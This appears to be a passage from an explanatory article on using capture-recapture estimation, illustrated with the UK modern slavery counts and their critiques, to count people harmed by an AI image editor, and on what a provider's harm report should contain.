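*Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) proposes estimating upper and lower bounds when the lists may depend on each other. With 45 people in common, the two lists contain 375 different people, and the formula adds 425 who are on neither. If being on one list triples the odds of being on the other, the number on neither list is three times as large. An analyst who thinks the true factor is between one and three would publish a range of 800 to 1,650, which includes the correct 1,200. The factor of three is a judgment that can't be tested using the overlap between two lists.

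### Using the log as one of the lists

The provider can use its own log as a list to estimate how many people don't know. Suppose the edits its classifier flagged show 3,700 different people, including 111 of the 120 people who reported a picture, or 92.5%. The estimated total is then 3,700 ÷ 0.925 = 4,000, with a range from chance of about 3,800 to 4,200.

This works even though 2,800 people could never have reported, as long as the classifier is equally good at detecting pictures of people who report and people who don't. If it often misses girls in religious dress, and those girls are also less likely to report, the estimate will be too low. The provider also has to leave out any edit it flagged because of a report, or the classifier will look better than it is.

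Together, the two estimates give the share of victims who know they are victims, which the survey of pupils could not measure. That share is 1,200 of 4,000, or 30%. If pupils are as likely to find out as other victims, dividing the survey's 0.3% by 30% gives the true rate of 1%.

Undercounting the people who know also leads to overcounting the pupils targeted. With the mistaken estimate of 800, the share who know would be 20%, and the estimated rate among pupils would rise to 1.5%.

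### Modern slavery in the UK

As chief scientific adviser to the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, Silverman used a version of this method to estimate how many people in the country were victims of modern slavery, such as forced labour or sexual exploitation, in 2013. Agencies had identified 2,744 potential victims, of whom only 221 (8%) appeared on more than one of the five lists he used. He estimated that there were 10,000 to 13,000 victims in total, which meant that the agencies knew of only 20–30% of them. The estimate was part of the government's strategy leading to the Modern Slavery Act 2015.

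With more than two lists, an analyst can allow for some pairs overlapping more or less than chance would predict. Silverman published his counts, and applying the simple two-list formula to them makes clear why he needed to do this. Here is the police list, with 1,169 people, paired with each of the others:

| Other list | People on it | Also on the police list | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
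| Local authorities | 94 | 21 | 5,200 |
| Charities and other non-government groups | 567 | 68 | 9,700 |
| Other government bodies | 807 | 81 | 11,600 |
| The general public | 336 | 11 | 35,700 |

Silverman suggested reasons for the extremes. Local authorities may refer victims to the police, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Tips from the public often lack the details needed to match them with other records, which has the opposite effect. His model adjusted for six such links between pairs of lists.

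Critics doubted that it had adjusted correctly. Whitehead, Jackson, Balch and Francis argued in *On the Unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2019) that the method was unsuitable for counting victims of slavery. Silverman and his co-authors had used the data to decide which links to include, then calculated the margin of error as if they had known the links in advance. Vincent, Bales and colleagues (2020) defended the method in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation*.

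The critics replied in *Whitehead et al. Response to “Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation”* (Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues, 2020). In their simulations, intervals that should have contained the true number 95% of the time did so as little as 39.1% of the time. They also fitted a different model to Silverman's data, which allowed for links among three lists at once and gave 5,552 victims, about half his estimate. They argued that standard statistical criteria could justify either model.

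In *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (2019), Silverman reanalysed the data with two other methods and got larger totals, about 22,000 to 23,000 victims. Without the general public's list, the same methods gave 11,000 to 12,000.

Binette and Steorts found a way to test such methods against a known answer. They estimated the number of people on one agency's list using only those people's appearances on the other lists. For example, the local authorities' list had 94 people, 40 of whom were on at least one other list, so the task was to estimate the 94 from the records of those 40. The estimates tended to be somewhat low but were often close, and they called the results "highly encouraging". However, the tests used very small datasets, some with only three people in the overlap, and they can't include victims whom no agency met.

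They also derived a formula for the error of a standard estimate in a large population:

relative error = *p*₀ × (e^γ − 1)

Here *p*₀ is the share of people on no list, and γ measures how much the lists depend on each other in ways the model leaves out. If there is no such dependence, γ and the error are both zero. In the example with 45 people in common, 69% of the people who know are on neither list, and the estimate is a third too low. If only 20% were on neither list, the same dependence would make the estimate 10% too low. The method is therefore most reliable when the lists include most of the victims.

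Dulce Rubio and colleagues applied a newer version of the method to three lists of people killed in Gaza from October 7, 2023 to June 30, 2024. They estimated 59,441 deaths, with a range of 50,708 to 68,173, which is about 26% more than the official count. Silverman's estimate, by contrast, was about four times the number the UK agencies had found.

Silverman wrote in *Understanding the nature of modern slavery in the UK* (2020) that his estimate had always been tentative and was probably conservative, and that repeating the exercise would probably not allow a meaningful comparison. The Office for National Statistics recommended against repeating it, and stated in *Modern slavery in the UK* (2020) that no suitable method existed for counting victims accurately.

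The method has since regained some support. Researchers at the University of Nottingham's Rights Lab recommended it in the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Modern Slavery Prevalence Estimation in the UK* (2025), calling it the most cost-efficient and least biased way to estimate the overall total. Silverman has worked at the Rights Lab, so their recommendation isn't entirely independent. The researchers also noted that the Home Office now merges multiple referrals of the same person into one record, which erases the overlap between sources that the method needs. An AI provider that merges a hotline's referral with the victim's own complaint would have the same problem.

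Even the critics' model gives twice as many victims as the agencies had found. We can therefore be fairly confident that the agencies missed a lot of people, but much less confident in any particular number between 5,000 and 23,000. Using capture–recapture to count victims of an AI system is likely to give a similar result.

### What a report should contain

Here is a report for one month of the image editor, using the numbers from the examples:

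| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| People targeted | 4,000 (3,800 to 4,200) |
| Rate in the group at risk | 1% of secondary pupils (0.7% to 1.3%) |
| Severity | 3,000 people in one picture each, 900 in 10, 100 in 80 |
| Share who are non-users | 100%, including account holders who took no part in the edit |
| Known gaps | Pictures altered after download; victims who aren't shown, such as blackmailed parents; any group whose pictures the classifier tends to miss |
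| Ordinary aggregate | 20,000 of 1 billion edits (0.002%) |

The ranges cover only chance variation, so the provider should also publish the assumptions and recalculate the results under different ones. For example, if pupils were less likely than other victims to learn of the pictures, their true rate would be higher than 1%.

A provider that turns severity into a single score has to decide how many mild cases equal one severe case. To estimate potential harm to teenagers, Yu and colleagues used experts' judgments to assign weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1 to the four levels of a clinical scale. Other experts might choose different weights, but readers can see these and try their own.

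Printing the ordinary aggregate beside the group rate makes it obvious when the average improves while the pupils' risk gets worse.

### A measure of the worst-off

A rate for pupils is useful only if the provider already suspects that pupils are at risk. The *worst-1% rate* is a more general measure. The analyst divides the population into groups, such as pupils and other residents, and ranks the groups by their rate of harm. The analyst then adds groups, starting with the highest rate, until they make up 1% of the population, taking part of the last group if necessary. The worst-1% rate is the average rate of harm among these people.

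Suppose a competing editor's users target 6,000 people a month, spread evenly across the country. In a population of 50 million, the worst-off 1% is 500,000 people. For the original editor, that group is the 300,000 pupils and 200,000 other residents.

| | Original editor | Competitor |
|---|---|---|
| People targeted | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Average rate | 0.008% | 0.012% |
| People targeted among the worst-off 500,000 | 3,004 | 60 |
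| Worst-1% rate | 0.6% | 0.012% |

The original editor is better on average, but its worst-1% rate is 50 times as high.

The measure can greatly overstate the risk to the worst-off groups if the groups are too small. Suppose an analyst divides the country into 50,000 neighbourhoods of 1,000 people each. The competitor's 6,000 victims are spread at random, but by chance a few hundred neighbourhoods have two or more of them. These neighbourhoods rank at the top, and the worst-1% rate comes out at about 0.17%, or 14 times the true risk. To avoid this, the analyst can use one month's data to find the worst-off groups and the next month's to measure their rate.

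### Objections to measuring small groups

Some cases that outside sources attribute to a provider may involve pictures made with other companies' tools, which can seriously inflate a capture–recapture estimate. If only 150 of the hotline's 300 cases involve the image editor, and all 30 matches are among them, the correct estimate is 120 × 150 ÷ 30 = 600 people, not 1,200. The provider can check the hotline's pictures against hashes of its own output, although a heavily altered picture might not match. Cases that nobody can trace should appear in a separate total for all tools, because leaving them out would make providers whose pictures are hard to trace appear to cause less harm.

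Measurement also costs money that could go to victims. Survivors at a Rights Lab workshop raised this objection to slavery estimates, which they also called "redundant" because they already knew their own experiences. Some became less sceptical after a second workshop. The researchers recommended an estimate every three years, partly because of cost.

Three years is far too slow for an AI product, but some of the work takes relatively little time. Labelling the 52,000 edits in the earlier sampling example would take about 430 hours at 30 seconds each, so the provider could do this every month and pay for a large survey once a year.

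The risk to privacy is harder to avoid. In a school with three victims, classmates might work out who they are from a published count. If a provider hides counts below 10 but publishes the district total, and only one school's count is hidden, anyone can recover it by subtracting the other schools' counts from the total. Publishing figures only for larger areas is safer. A regulator could receive the full table in confidence, but parents would still not learn that their children's school was one of the worst.

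Some developers may worry that a count of victims will make providers refuse too much, since a provider could reduce its count to zero by refusing to edit any picture of a person. Suppose a stricter filter halves the number of people targeted, from 4,000 to 2,000, but also refuses 1% of the editor's roughly 200 million ordinary edits of people. That is 2 million wrongly refused edits a month, or 1,000 for each person protected. Many people would accept that trade-off, since a refused edit usually does little harm, but they can't judge it unless the provider publishes both numbers. The trade-off isn't always this large, as the best model in Al Hasan and Biswas's comparison rarely refused harmless requests and rarely complied with harmful ones.

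A more fundamental objection is that only the total matters. If being in a fake nude is equally bad for everyone, then 6,000 victims are worse than 4,000, wherever they live. Economists often compare policies this way, by adding up costs and benefits. However, Nokhiz and colleagues point out that traditional methods of dealing with externalities can prioritize efficiency over equity.

The objection is right about the choice between the two editors, at least if the harms are equal. If we ranked the editors only by their worst-1% rate, the competitor's users could target almost 300,000 people a month before the competitor ranked below the original editor, which would be absurd. But the harms may not be equal. A girl at a school where boys have done this to 30 of her classmates may not feel safe anywhere, and the 80th picture of one person may do more or less damage than the first picture of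 another.

The group rate is useful even to someone who cares only about the total, because it shows where prevention would do the most good. Warning 300,000 pupils would reach three-quarters of the original editor's targets, while warning any 300,000 people would reach only 0.6% of the competitor's targets.

### Who could do this, and how to judge the result

A provider can on its own count the people in its log, but it has an interest in a low number. An outside auditor could relabel a random sample of the edits and check how the provider grouped them by person. Regulators may be able to require the provider to share some of the data.

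Matching the provider's reports with a hotline's cases is more sensitive, because neither organization should learn who contacted the other. Silverman notes that a trusted person often matches slavery data and can't reveal the details. In a study of New Orleans, even Silverman received lists labelled only A to H. A national statistics office or a university could do the matching for AI harms, and the statistics office could also run the survey.

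Readers usually have to judge a report without access to any of these data. Suppose a provider announces that it blocked 980,000 abusive requests, resolved 95% of complaints within a day, and found abuse in only 0.002% of edits. Even if all of this is true, a reader can't tell whether the product harmed 400 people or 40,000. A serious report estimates how many people were harmed, or explains why the provider can't.

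A good report also specifies what the provider didn't measure. Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of the 210 AI safety benchmarks they reviewed specified which risks they left out. If a provider has changed a definition or a detection threshold, it should ideally calculate the new figure using both the old and new versions. Readers should be suspicious if the groups change every year and the new ones always look better.

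The best sign of a good report is that the provider publishes enough data for someone else to reach a different answer. Silverman's table included the 11 people who were on both the public's list and the police's, so his critics could fit their own model to his counts and halve his estimate. If he had published only "10,000 to 13,000", they could not have tested his estimate this way.
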